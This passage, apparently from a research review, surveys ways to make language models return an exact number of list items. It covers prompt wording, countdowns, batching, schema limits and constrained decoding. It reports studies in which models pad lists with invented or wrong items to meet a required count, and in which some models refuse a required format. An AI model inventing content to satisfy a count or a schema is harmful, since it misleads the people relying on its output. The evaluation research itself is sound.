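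The study used ratings from 4,995 users of the film site MovieLens. Each prompt listed ten films that a user had liked and asked for ten recommendations. For the hit rate, the only correct answer was one film that the user had liked later. The team trained Llama 3 8B for this task in several ways and compared four systems. All four were trained for the task, so the study has no zero-shot baseline, and its exact-count rates don't show how often a model without that training returns ten items.

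| System | Lists with exactly ten entries | Entries outside the catalogue | Repeated entries | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 0.06% | 2.08% | 3.12% | 7.47% |
| Basic training, constrained decoding | 0.02% | 0.00% | 4.86% | 7.43% |
| Catalogue-constrained training | 100% | 0.00% | 10.56% | 9.89% |
| Same, with varied prompts in training | 100% | 0.00% | 8.01% | 10.67% |

With basic training, only three of the 4,995 lists had exactly ten entries. Goksu and colleagues then applied constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a required format, to the same model. After the model writes the marker that opens a film title, the software allows only tokens that continue a title in the catalogue, and it allows the closing marker only once the title is complete.

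This guarantees that titles are valid, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be ten. Between titles, the model can write any token, including one that ends the list, and the software doesn't block films already listed. Invalid titles disappeared, but only one list had exactly ten entries, and repeats became more common.

The exact-count rate reached 100% only after the team changed the training. The new method changes how the model learns to choose tokens within a title, so it is not obvious why the model also learned to stop after ten. The decoder still didn't enforce the count, and the researchers present the 100% as an observed result, not a guarantee.

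The change in hit rate is hard to interpret for the reason Goksu and colleagues give. It rose from 7.43% to 9.89% when the lists became uniform, but the paper doesn't report whether the earlier lists were too short or too long. If they were too short, length could explain much of the rise, or all of it if the lists averaged seven and a half entries and every place was equally likely to contain the target film. If they were too long and the scorer used only the first ten entries, length would explain none of it.

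Comparisons were easier to interpret once every list had ten entries. The team compared titles written as "The Matrix" with the original MovieLens form, "Matrix, The". The original form raised the hit rate from 10.67% to 12.47%. One possible reason is that moving "The" to the front makes 18.4% of the catalogue begin with the same token, so the model has less information when it generates the start of a title. Both forms produced similar shares of repeated entries (8.01% and 8.43%), so a difference in usable length is unlikely to explain the gain.

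The control is less complete than 100% suggests, because repeated films count toward the ten. If 8% of entries repeat an earlier one, the average list has about 9.2 different films, and between about 9% and 80% of lists have fewer than ten, depending on how the repeats are distributed.

Repeated films matter for the demographic tests, which use the Jaccard index to compare sets of films. Before the team balanced the training data, the average overlap between lists with and without a gender description was 0.831, roughly that of two ten-film lists that share nine films. Training on equal numbers of examples from men and women lowered the overlap to 0.824. One extra repeat in fewer than a tenth of the lists could cause a change of that size. The paper doesn't report repeats for the balanced models or for prompts with descriptions, so readers can't rule this out.

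Balancing by gender lowered the hit rate from 12.47% to 11.32% and widened the gap between men and women from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. Balancing by age narrowed the gap between younger and older users from 0.69 to 0.38 points and barely changed the hit rate. With only 3,620 men and 1,375 women in the test, chance could produce a gender gap of a percentage point. The team also trained each version only once, so the small changes in these gaps are weak evidence about the effect of balancing.

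The study's main fairness measure does not correct for list length. It averages the overlap for each demographic group and subtracts the lowest average from the highest. Suppose that adding "male" to the prompt leaves every list unchanged, while adding "female" makes the model stop after eight of the same ten films. The overlaps are 1.00 and 0.80, so the measure is 0.20, almost four times the 0.052 that Goksu and colleagues report for gender before balancing. Giving women fewer recommendations would also be unfair, but it would need a different remedy from recommending them different films.

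Goksu and colleagues took this measure from a 2023 study of ChatGPT's recommendations, and they cite several later fairness tests of language models. They don't report whether any of those tests checked the length of the lists. Anyone who relies on the results should look for how many items the model returned for each group, or count them if the researchers have released the lists.

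## Wording the prompt to get the full number

Changing the prompt is usually the easiest way to lengthen short lists, because it works with any model and needs little new code. The options range from adding one word to making several calls for each list. Researchers have tested most of them on word counts, so there is less evidence on item counts.

### Ask for "exactly" ten

Asking for "exactly ten items" rules out reading ten as a maximum. In *BELLMAN*, Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving Gemma 3 27B a word limit for summaries, and "Summarize in exactly N words" brought the summaries closest to the requested length. They also found that several model families followed word limits much better than token limits, which is a reason to state the number of items rather than the length of the list.

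Asking for "at least ten" items may not get the full number, since models follow minimums less reliably than maximums. In *LIFEBench*, 25 of the 26 models scored higher when the word target was a maximum than when it was a minimum. Part of this gap is unavoidable because even a very short answer satisfies a maximum.

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, reached a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. They had one model edit prompts to control the length of another model's answers, then summarise which edits worked. The summaries for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list minimum word counts among the strategies that fail. But the scoring code checked only whether an answer had fewer than 50 words, so a minimum was unlikely to help. The summary for o4-mini recommends a high minimum.

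A prompt for "up to ten" items permits a list of four. "At least ten" permits fifteen, so it needs a rule for the extra items, such as keeping the first ten. "Exactly ten" avoids both problems when enough correct items exist. When too few exist, it encourages padding, and Barali and Paudel found more padding in extraction with "exactly k" than with "up to k". Changing the wording this way keeps the prompt zero-shot and is fair if every model gets the same prompt wording.

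### Number the lines and require every item

Numbering the lines gives the model a running count, but *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* suggests that listing items one at a time already helps it keep count. When Qwen3-8B had to state a total immediately, it spread its attention across all the records in a passage. When it listed them first, its attention moved from one record to the next. The researchers could then use its internal activity to identify how many records it had listed, with 98% accuracy. When it gave only a total, they could identify the number of records in the passage with 46% accuracy. They saw key parts of the same process in lists with plain bullets, so numbers may add little to a list of ten.

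Numbering can also encourage a model to fill every line, even with a repeat or a placeholder. In reranking, the passages already have numbers, so a second set could confuse the model or the parser. Labelling the passages with letters would avoid this.

When the prompt contains all the items, it can state that every one must appear in the answer. The RankVicuna paper added this instruction to its ChatGPT prompt and reported fewer failures than the earlier reranking study, although the two studies may have counted different things as failures. The instruction suits reordering, but it has no clear meaning when the prompt asks for open suggestions, because nobody can list every possible item.

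Adding many such rules can backfire. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested prompts with up to twelve constraints, including set numbers of sentences and paragraphs, and found that models became less likely to follow each constraint as the number grew. A long block of counting rules could therefore make a model less likely to stick to the topic or the catalogue, so the evaluator should check those as well as the count.

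### Put the format in a system prompt

A system prompt is an instruction that the software sends separately from the user's request. It can set the format for a whole evaluation without changing the individual questions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected zero-shot answers, meaning answers given without worked examples, from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. When scoring required an exact match, they added system prompts such as "Respond only with a number" so that code could score as many answers as possible.

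Those benchmarks needed a single answer, so the study doesn't show that a system prompt makes lists longer. A system prompt can reduce the number of lists that look short or empty only because a parser failed to read them. But a strict format also has risks, since Dai and Fan found that two models failed with a server error whenever they had to reply with only a number.

Models given the same system prompt may still receive different text. Barali and Paudel report that Olmo 3.1's chat format adds a default system prompt and that gpt-oss's adds one containing the current date. An evaluator should save the full text that each model receives.

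The wording changes above can fit in one short prompt. For example, a shop might want ten games from a catalogue with plenty of suitable ones.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Before | Suggest 10 board games from the catalogue below for a family with young children. |
| After | Suggest exactly 10 different board games from the catalogue below for a family with young children. Number them from 1 to 10, with one title per line and no other text. |

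Both versions have the same k, catalogue and customer, and the same games would be correct answers to either. The second only makes the count and format explicit. Adding "popular" or "include at least two card games" would change which answers are correct, so any change in the score could come from the new task. Adding "guess if you are unsure" would change how the model should treat doubtful items. If the catalogue might contain fewer than ten suitable games, the prompt should include an instruction for that case.

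### Make the model count as it writes

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, had models print a countdown alongside their text. For a target of five words, the model writes a marker numbered 5, then a word, then a marker numbered 4, and so on down to zero. Code removes the markers afterwards. The latest marker shows how many words remain, so the model doesn't have to keep count of the words it has written.

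The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4.1's rate of exactly correct lengths rose from below 30% to above 95% on MT-Bench-LI, a set of general instructions with word targets. However, the paper's detailed results for MT-Bench-LI show a rise from 9.7% to 74.9%. The abstract's figures are closer to a separate result on news summaries, where the rate rose from 30.4% to 96.0%. The improvement is large in either case.

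The table gives the MT-Bench-LI results for GPT-4.1. A second model judged the quality of the answers. In the last two methods, the model writes new versions until the length is right or it has made 15 attempts.

| Method | Exact length | Average extra rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 9.7% | 0 | 4.84 |
| Countdown | 74.9% | 0 | 4.06 |
| Draft, then countdown in the same output | 66.9% | 0 | 5.33 |
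| Repeated attempts, without earlier versions | 32.0% | 11.6 | 4.23 |
| Repeated attempts, with earlier versions | 67.4% | 8.2 | 5.78 |

The countdown alone lowered GPT-4.1's quality score. Writing a draft first raised the score above its original level but made the output longer. The effect on quality varied between models. GPT-4o's score barely changed, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 3.65 to 3.98.

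With the countdown, Qwen3-8B hit the exact length 40.6% of the time instead of 2.3%, but its average error grew from 23 words to 464. The model o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers. Xie and Lee suspect this happened because the countdown resembled a request to reveal its hidden reasoning. They suggest a simpler instruction for models that do badly with the countdown. That may be sensible in a product, but in a comparison it would give different models different prompts.

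This experiment used a countdown to control the number of words. For a list of ten, the same method would count down items, labeling the first 10 and the last 1. This should be easier than counting words because the list needs only ten markers. In a ranked list, however, the model might put its best item last, as in a chart countdown. The prompt should state that the best item comes first, and the parser should take each item's rank from its position in the list instead of the printed number.

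The available tests on items don't settle whether a countdown would help. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models listed the objects in an image and also stated how many there were. When the list came first, its length differed from the true total by an average of only 0.04 objects for GPT-6.1 and 0.02 for Sonnet 5.5, but the totals they stated in the same responses were off by 7.78 and 10.48 on average.

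Asking for the list before the counts, rather than after, also reduced the error in counts taken from the list, by 39.4% for GPT-6.1 and 92.3% for Sonnet 5.5. A prompt that makes a model state a total before listing could therefore make the list worse. But the number of items depended on the image in this study and on the passage in *Targeted Retrieval*, so neither study tested whether models stop at a number set by the prompt.

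Extended reasoning gives a model another chance to count the items before it answers. In Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's tests, it made very short lists rarer in some models but not in others. It also uses more tokens and can change which items the model recalls or selects. An evaluator who turns it on for one model should therefore turn it on for every model that supports it, and report which models don't.

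An evaluator could test whether counting down helps by asking for lists of 10, 20 and 50 items and, at each length, comparing plain bullets, ascending numbers and descending numbers. If the topic has plenty of items and the rest of the prompt stays the same, any difference in how often the model returns exactly the number requested would come from the labels.

### Ask again for the missing items

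If a model returns only seven of the ten items requested, the evaluator can ask for three more and include the original list so that the model can avoid repeating items. Xie and Lee's experiment gives some support for this, since GPT-4.1 reached the exact word count much more often when it could see its previous drafts.

If a model has already given every correct item, asking it for more can lead it to add incorrect ones. Barali and Paudel tested this with documents that contained fewer items than the requested minimum. When a model returned fewer than the minimum, they sent its answer back once with an error message that repeated the minimum. Before this follow-up, 10.0% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers in these cases had more items than the document contained, and afterwards 69.0% did. Kimi K3's share rose even further, from 14.0% to 78.3%.

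These results don't show what happens when more correct items exist, which is when a second request is most useful, but they show that the follow-up should not simply repeat the error. A more careful follow-up would ask for "up to three more items that are not already in the list" and say that the model may reply "none". Barali and Paudel did not test a follow-up that allowed a shorter list.

Asking again is still zero-shot, because the model sees its own earlier answer but no solved example. However, it gives the system that fell short an extra attempt. Suppose system A returns ten items and system B returns seven, and each has five correct. If B gets a second call and adds three items, one of them correct, it wins six to five, even though A had no second call to replace its wrong items.

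One fair solution is to score the first answers as the main result and report the completed lists separately. Another is to give every system a second call to revise or complete its list, but this can produce a different winner than comparing single answers would.

### Split a large request into batches

Ten requests for ten items may work better than one request for 100, but not simply because shorter lists have fewer chances to go wrong. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* describes a simple model in which each step in a list fails independently with the same probability. If that probability is 1%, a list of ten is complete 90% of the time, but ten separate lists of ten are all complete only 37% of the time, the same as one list of 100.

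Asking for items in batches helps if the failure rate per item rises as the list gets longer, which can happen when a model skips items or stops early. The evaluator can also repeat a failed batch without discarding the rest, although this gives the model another attempt.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) collected random values from models in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, a benchmark of 448 problems such as drawing a number from a given probability distribution. In one experiment on the text and code problems, they compared asking for a single value per call with asking for a list of 10 or 35. They repeated the calls and merged the lists until they had at least 100 values, then kept the first 100. With three full lists of 35, for example, they would discard the last five values.

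Each request asked for at most 35 values because models consistently skipped values or cut off the output when asked for more. Merging the lists from several requests gives every model the same final number of values even if some lists are short, but a model that returns only eight values when asked for ten needs 13 calls instead of 10 to reach 100.

The number of values requested per call also affected their quality. The table shows the percentage of problems for which a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the 100 values came from the correct distribution.

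| Model | One value per call | 10 per call | 35 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 34.9 | 52.0 | 41.2 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 16.3 | 30.7 | 26.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

Ministral led OLMo by ten points with one value per call but by only 2.5 points with 35 values per call. OLMo and Llama had similar scores with single values but very different scores with lists. An evaluator who chooses the batch size after seeing the scores could make one model look much better. The evaluator should choose the batch size using questions outside the comparison and use the same size for every model.

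Merging lists from several calls is harder when the items must be different. Random values can repeat, so Abaskohi and colleagues didn't need to remove duplicates. But if two calls each return ten science-fiction films and six titles appear in both lists, the merged list has only 14 films. The second prompt can include the first list and ask for other films, although models may still repeat items when the earlier list is long.

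The evaluator can also divide the topic into parts that don't overlap, for example by asking for five films from each of four decades. This changes the task, because the best twenty films may not be spread evenly across the decades. Dividing the work suits extraction better, because each batch can cover a section of the document. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* describes a similar system, in which a program controls the order of the work and makes repeated, independent attempts, so the model handles only one small part at a time. According to the paper, this covers items a single pass would miss. Repeated attempts can also add false items, so the evaluator should check precision as well as completeness.

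### Merge several prompts or samples

A model can return different items for the same request if the evaluator rewords the prompt or lets the model choose tokens with some randomness. Merging the lists fills places that a single list left empty. The evaluator can also rank an item higher if it appears in several lists, an approach used with six prompts in the second GPT-3 entry at TSAR-2022.

Merging uses more compute than a single follow-up call does, and it needs a good way to recognise duplicates. If the code treats "Catan" and "The Settlers of Catan" as different games, it will split the game's votes and may include it twice in the final list. Merging can also favour items that a model gives often over equally correct but unusual ones.

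Cutting the merged list to ten equalizes length but not the number of attempts. A system that merges six lists has many more candidates to choose from than a system with one, and the votes add information that a single list lacks. A fair comparison would give every system the same number of calls and the same merging rule, and would also report the single-call result. To test whether length caused the improvement, the evaluator can cut each merged list to the length of the original list, much as Mohan and colleagues did for keyphrases.

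### Worked examples and tuned prompts

A prompt stops being zero-shot when it includes a solved example, even one on an unrelated topic. Xie and Lee's countdown prompt contains a correct five-word example and several examples of mistakes, so it isn't zero-shot by this definition. The "one-shot" in their title means the model produces the text in a single call. Removing the examples would make the prompt zero-shot, but their results may not apply to that version.

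An instruction such as "write one title after each number" describes a format, while a finished list of ten games is a worked example. A blank template is closer to an instruction because it contains no answers. A worked example may help the model return the full number of items, but it can also influence which items the model chooses or lead it to copy them. The comparison can still be fair if every model receives the same example, but the evaluator should call it few-shot.

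A zero-shot prompt can still favour one model. If an evaluator tries twenty wordings on model A, picks the best and then uses it for model B, the wording has been tuned only for A. The effect could be large, since in the earlier reranking results GPT-4o-mini omitted passages far more often with one prompt than with another.

Tuning prompts separately for each model can also change the comparison. Kalibhat and colleagues measured how often a short series of edits to a prompt brought an answer under 50 words. Without tuned strategies, the success rate was 30% for both GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. With strategies tuned for each model, it was 49% for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-5 mini. Even with equal tuning effort, the result therefore partly measures how well each model responds to tuning.

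A fix that works for one model may also fail for another, because similar errors can have different causes. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Qwen models and Gemma 27B made the same kind of counting error, but adjusting their internal activity modestly helped Qwen and had almost no effect on Gemma. The experiment did not change the models' prompts, but it is a reason to test any fix on each model.

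The simplest fair design is to choose one zero-shot prompt before the comparison and use it for every model. To find each model's best performance, the evaluator can tune a prompt for each model, with the same number of trials and a separate set of questions. Reporting both results would show how much of a model's lead depends on the wording.

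## Forcing the full number, and the false items that result

A model can still stop early after the prompt is changed, but constrained decoding can prevent this by blocking the end of the list until it has k entries. This guarantees the number of entries but not their correctness.

### How software enforces a count

A JSON list is enclosed in square brackets, with commas between entries. In a schema, minItems and maxItems set the list's minimum and maximum length, so setting both to 10 requires exactly ten entries. *Bounded Arrays*, a guide from dottxt, which sells structured-output software, recommends such limits because some programs break when a list is empty and others when it has dozens of entries.

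If a developer only pastes the schema into the prompt, the model can still return fewer items than the schema's minimum. To enforce the minimum, the developer sends the schema to software that supports constrained decoding, which converts it into a grammar, a set of rules for what text can come next. At each step, the software excludes every token that would break these rules, then picks from the rest using the model's probabilities.

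Suppose a schema requires three drug names, but the clinical note in the prompt mentions only aspirin.

1. The model writes an opening bracket and then "aspirin" in quotation marks.
2. The model gives the closing bracket a probability of 95% and a comma 4%. The list has only one entry, so the software blocks the bracket and picks the comma.
3. Another entry has to follow the comma, so the model opens a new pair of quotation marks. Between them it can write almost anything, including "paracetamol", "daily", "N/A" or "aspirin" again.
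4. After the second entry, the software blocks the closing bracket again, and the model writes a third.
5. The list now has three entries, so the software allows the closing bracket. If maxItems is also 3, it blocks the comma and the list has to end.

At step 2, the model correctly favoured ending the list, but the software overrode it. The grammar controls the list's form and length, whereas the constraint in the film recommendation study controlled the titles but not their number.

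A list forced to full length can still have too few usable items, counted as m. When Barali and Paudel required a minimum number of items for documents that had too few correct ones to meet it, 16% of the entries were repeats and 6% were placeholders.

### Which services enforce a minimum

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists both keywords as supported, except in fine-tuned models, where using them causes an error. According to the guide, the model always tries to follow the schema, so it can invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. An output can still break the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches the token limit.

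Anthropic's service can enforce a non-empty list but not a list of ten. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, minItems, which sets a list's minimum length, can only be 0 or 1, and any other limit on length causes an error. Some of Anthropic's code libraries avoid the error by rewriting the schema. dottxt, which last checked in February 2026, reports that these libraries remove the unsupported limit, add it to the field's description as text and check the response after it arrives. A developer who sets a minimum of ten may therefore believe the service enforces it, when the model only receives it as text. Barali and Paudel report that Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, can't enforce a minimum above one either.

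Google's position is less clear. A copy of its Gemini guide on Apidog includes an example with both limits set to three. However, Google Cloud's *Structured output* warns that long array limits can help make a schema too complex, which causes an error. In a post on Google's developer forum, *500 INTERNAL error when using structured output with large "maxItems"*, a user reports that requests with a minimum of 100 failed every time.

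Other software can drop the limit without raising an error. A developer's blog post, *AI SDK Google silently strips minItems maxItems*, describes a library that removed the `minItems` and `maxItems` keywords before sending requests to Gemini. Databricks' *Structured outputs* states that the company's model services don't enforce size limits on lists.

An evaluator can test whether a service enforces a minimum list length by setting the minimum to five items and writing a prompt that asks for only one. A single output with fewer than five items proves that it doesn't. The test needs several runs, because a model may sometimes follow the minimum even when the service doesn't enforce it.

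If a comparison enforces ten items for an OpenAI model but can only show the number to Claude, the two models face different conditions, which affects fairness. A schema with ten separate required fields, item_1 to item_10, could solve this because both companies enforce required fields. It would force ten entries from every model, with the same risk of false ones.

### What happens when a document has too few items

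Barali and Paudel's study is the most direct test of what models add to a list when forced to return the full number of items. They registered their plan publicly before the main run, which left less room to choose analyses that suited the results. Their 558 documents included emails, receipts, job adverts, medical case reports, product reviews and passages from novels, each with zero to six correct items.

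The researchers ran eight open-weight models, with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, under every condition on their own hardware. They ran six more on hosted services as a reference. The table gives the main results for the first eight when k was 3 or 5. The first two columns of figures cover only documents with fewer than k correct items, and the last column covers all documents with at least one correct item.

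| Condition | Lists with more than n usable items | Lists with exactly k entries | Correct items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 5.6% | 17.0% |
| "Up to k" in the prompt | 42.7% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k" in the prompt | 50.9% | 39.0% | 21.6% |
| Maximum shown in the schema | 35.7% | 15.5% | 20.9% |
| Minimum shown in the schema | 55.4% | 35.5% | 18.2% |
| Minimum shown, "fewer is fine" added | 31.0% | 15.0% | 24.3% |
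| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 71.8% | 8.6% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 78.5% | 13.6% |

When models saw no number, 34.5% of their lists had more usable items than the document had correct ones. Showing a minimum increased this to 55.4%, and enforcing it increased it to 90.1%. The 90.1% is mostly a result of the design, because a list of three usable items must be too long if the document has only two. The figure isn't 100% because models filled some places with repeats or placeholders.

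The 34.5% comes from ordinary extraction errors, such as mistaking a statement for a request. To separate these from the effect of the minimum, Barali and Paudel also analyzed only the documents where a model had returned the right number of items without being given a count. On those, a shown minimum made 35.2% of lists too long, compared with 5.0% for a shown maximum. The schema therefore had little effect, and the minimum caused most of the padding.

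An evaluator who judged these lists by their exact-count rate would reach the wrong conclusion. Enforcement raised the share of lists with exactly k entries from 5.6% to 71.8%, but every one of these documents had fewer than k correct items to list.

With enforcement, the share of correct items that models missed also fell from 17.0% to 8.6%, mostly because of the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. It often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, where the parser couldn't read it, and constrained decoding prevented that. Averaged over the other seven models, the share fell only from 9.9% to 7.6%.

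When a document had at least k correct items, showing the model the minimum didn't lengthen its lists. They were 0.15 entries shorter on average than when it saw no number, and the share of missed items barely changed. This supports the view that models add false items when there are too few correct ones to reach the minimum.

Even a minimum of one can cause padding. On 105 documents with no correct items, models returned at least one usable entry 34.9% of the time when no number was given, 42.3% when the schema showed a minimum of one, and 82.4% when the software enforced it. A minimum of one is also the most common in practice. In a collection of 9,542 real-world schemas, 7.7% set a minimum of at least one on a list of strings or objects, but only 0.3% set a minimum of two or more. The study deliberately chose many documents with too few items, so its padding rates don't show how often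 padding occurs in everyday use.

### Most padding is real text

Much of the padding came from the document itself. Given a receipt for a single product, Qwen3.5-9B listed the product, "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". Asked for five skills from a job advert that mentioned one, Olmo 3.1 32B added Java, Python, React JS and Redux, although the instructions excluded tools. Models invented items less often. Ministral 3 14B found all three drugs in a case report, then added a contrast agent and a sedative, each marked "(if applicable)".

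A matching program classified the extra entries. When a minimum was shown, 62.9% were real text of the wrong kind, 29.5% were invented, and most of the rest were fragments of correct items. When a minimum was enforced, 79.6% were real text of the wrong kind and 9.9% were invented. The program was least reliable at recognising inventions, and correcting its results against the researchers' own labels lowered the 29.5% to 23.4%.

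Checking that each entry appears in the document therefore catches only some of the padding. This check removed nearly all the invented entries, but 46.6% of the extra entries passed it when the minimum was shown and 65.6% when it was enforced. It also rejected about a fifth of the correct entries because they weren't exact copies of the source text.

### Wording that allows a shorter list

The phrase "up to k" allows a shorter list, yet it raised the share of lists that were too long from 34.5% to 42.7%. It also made lists shorter on average. Barali and Paudel explain that including a number moves list lengths towards k, shortening long lists and lengthening short ones. Part of the effect may come from another change in these prompts, which also replaced the instruction to "list all" items.

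"Exactly k" raised the share further, to 50.9%. The difference between the two phrases was especially large for Gemma 4 31B, which returned too many items in 16.5% of lists with "up to k" and 50.9% with "exactly k". Over all documents, including those with enough items, "up to k" had the best F1, at 0.60, compared with 0.53 when the prompt gave no number.

Another option is to keep the minimum in the schema and add a sentence telling the model to list all the available items if there are fewer than k. This reduced the share of overlong lists to 31.0%, slightly below the rate with no number. But models then missed 24.3% of correct items instead of 17.0%. Excluding Qwen3.5-0.8B, the share missed rose from 9.9% to 18.4%.

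Adding the sentence to the shown minimum increased missed items much more for Olmo than for Gemma. Gemma's overlong lists fell from 62.5% to 16.0%, while its missed items rose only from 5.2% to 7.9%. Olmo's overlong lists fell from 57.8% to 18.7%, but its missed items rose from 12.9% to 34.6%. Giving every model the same sentence is fair in that the prompts are identical, but it could still change which model scores higher.

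Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum gives the model a truthful way to fill the remaining places. This option reduced the share of overlong lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models rarely used "N/A" and still returned too many items in 89.6% and 83.0% of lists. Ministral used it too often. Its share of overlong lists fell from 97.2% to 24.3%, but its share of missed items rose from 9.9% to 29.4%.

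### Automatic retries and extended reasoning

Many software libraries check a response against the schema and, if it fails, automatically send it back to the model with the error message. One such retry caused the sharp rise in padding described earlier for Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi K3. In the other two models tested, the share of overlong lists also rose, from 11.2% to 44.0% for Gemma and from 21.5% to 81.6% for Ministral.

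These figures cover only cases where both the answer and the document had fewer than k items. Many of those answers were already the right length, so the retry replaced good lists with padded ones. An evaluator who saves only the final answer can't see this. The same could happen with a library that checks Anthropic's responses after they arrive, if the developer's code retries whenever the check fails.

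Extended reasoning didn't prevent padding. When the model was shown a minimum, extended reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of overlong lists from 43–47% to 81–83% across three runs. Gemma's share rose only from 61.8% to 66.1%. A phrase search found that the reasoning mentioned the shortage of items in 88–89% of Qwen's overlong lists, so the model had usually recognised the problem before padding the list.

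### Is padding just obedience?

The schema set a minimum of three items, so a model that returns three has arguably followed its instructions. Barali and Paudel accept that this is part of the explanation, although they give priority to the instruction about the document. Calling the extra items a failure depends on that choice, but their main measure doesn't, because it records only how much the minimum lengthens a list.

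They also point out that a maximum barely increased padding, that a minimum added none when enough items existed, and that most models shortened their lists when told they could. These results show that the minimum caused the padding, but they don't settle whether the model was wrong to comply, because a model that was following instructions correctly would produce the same results. The dispute matters less for comparing models, since "GRAND TOTAL" isn't a product regardless of why it was listed.

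The study included no closed models, which many companies use for extraction. This is the more serious limitation, and the researchers call it the study's main gap. They accept that closed models may pad less. They ruled out Claude because a Claude model had helped to prepare the answer lists.

### Closed models and required fields

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested four closed and nine open-weight models on questions with no correct answer. In one test, the model saw a social media post and its number of likes and replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe people's reactions. It answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or in JSON that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a representative reaction. The table shows how often some of the models invented an answer.

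| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the schema itself causes models to invent answers. GPT-5.5 is strong evidence for this, because it almost never invented an answer in prose but always did with the schema. Most of the other models provide weaker evidence. Sonnet and several open-weight models already invented answers in nearly every prose response, so the schema could not raise their rate much.

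Haiku's rate was 0% because it refused to use the required format in all 40 trials, not because it completed the form truthfully. Opus refused in 39 of 53. An evaluator's parser would probably record these answers as unreadable or empty, although they were more accurate than GPT-5.5's.

Usman then enforced the schema for five open-weight models but still allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. In 40 trials each, none used this option for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two used it twelve times in total for a less important field, the level of controversy, so the models could return the honest answer but rarely did.

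The 100% for GPT-5.5 counts every answer in which any required field contained an unsupported claim, so it doesn't show how often the model padded a list. A second test scored the fields separately, using support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, entries in the list of complaints in three, and a customer quotation in none. The mood field offered a fixed set of choices, whereas in a text field the model could write that no information was available. A minimum count may therefore do less harm with GPT-5.5 than with the open-weight models in Barali and Paudel's study, though 20 trials are too few to be confident.

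### A number in the prompt can change the count without improving the answer

Models can also invent items to match a number in an ordinary prompt. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 passages by learners of English and stated an error count for each that was sometimes two too low and sometimes two too high.

The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when the number was high, or 82% to 94% of the difference. The two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more, but they reported too few errors under every condition, so the smaller increase doesn't make them more accurate.

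In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, it listed the same error and five false ones, and still missed the other three. Four of the false errors were nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

Even telling the model the correct number of errors helped much less than it seemed to. Yang used a score that compares the reported number of errors with the true number, without checking which errors the model found. In a test on 83 of the passages, stating the true number raised this score by 0.22 on average, but raised a score for the corrections themselves by only 0.04. So even when k equals n, a list of the right length can contain many wrong items.

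### When the model runs out of facts

When Ivgi and colleagues asked language models for 25 facts on topics with far fewer true answers, the lists began with correct facts, continued with invented ones and ended with repetitions. Removing the repetitions would still leave the invented facts in the middle.

Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, tested a case where enough correct answers existed. They gave seven models the profiles of 21 patients and asked for the side effects of each patient's radiation treatment. The reference answers, which came from consent forms and a team of cancer specialists, contained about 20 to 30 side effects for most treatments. One version of the prompt set no number, and another specified 20 to 30.

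Asking for 20 to 30 items reduced precision for every model, by 0.09 to 0.52. Recall barely improved, and it fell for four of the seven models.

| Model | Precision, no number | Change with 20–30 items | Recall, no number | Change with 20–30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.47 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | −0.52 | 0.25 | +0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | −0.33 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
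| o4-mini | 0.79 | −0.20 | 0.57 | +0.07 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

Llama's drop was the smallest only because its precision was already very low. For a reference containing 25 side effects, the averages suggest that Gemma's list grew from about 8 items to about 24 but gained less than one correct item, while GPT-5.3's grew from about 19 to 25 and gained no correct items.

Some of the added items may be real side effects missing from the reference, which would make the true loss of precision smaller. But n still shouldn't be treated as the only thing that matters, because there were enough correct answers to fill the list and the models couldn't produce them.

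Supplying the possible answers largely solved the problem. In another version, the prompt contained the specialists' full list of side effects, and the models had to choose those that applied to the patient. Asking for 20 to 30 choices then raised Mistral's recall from 0.49 to 0.91, while its precision barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.85. GPT-5.3's recall stayed about the same and its precision fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception, as its precision fell from 0.63 to 0.22 because it selected far too many items.

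### When forcing is safe

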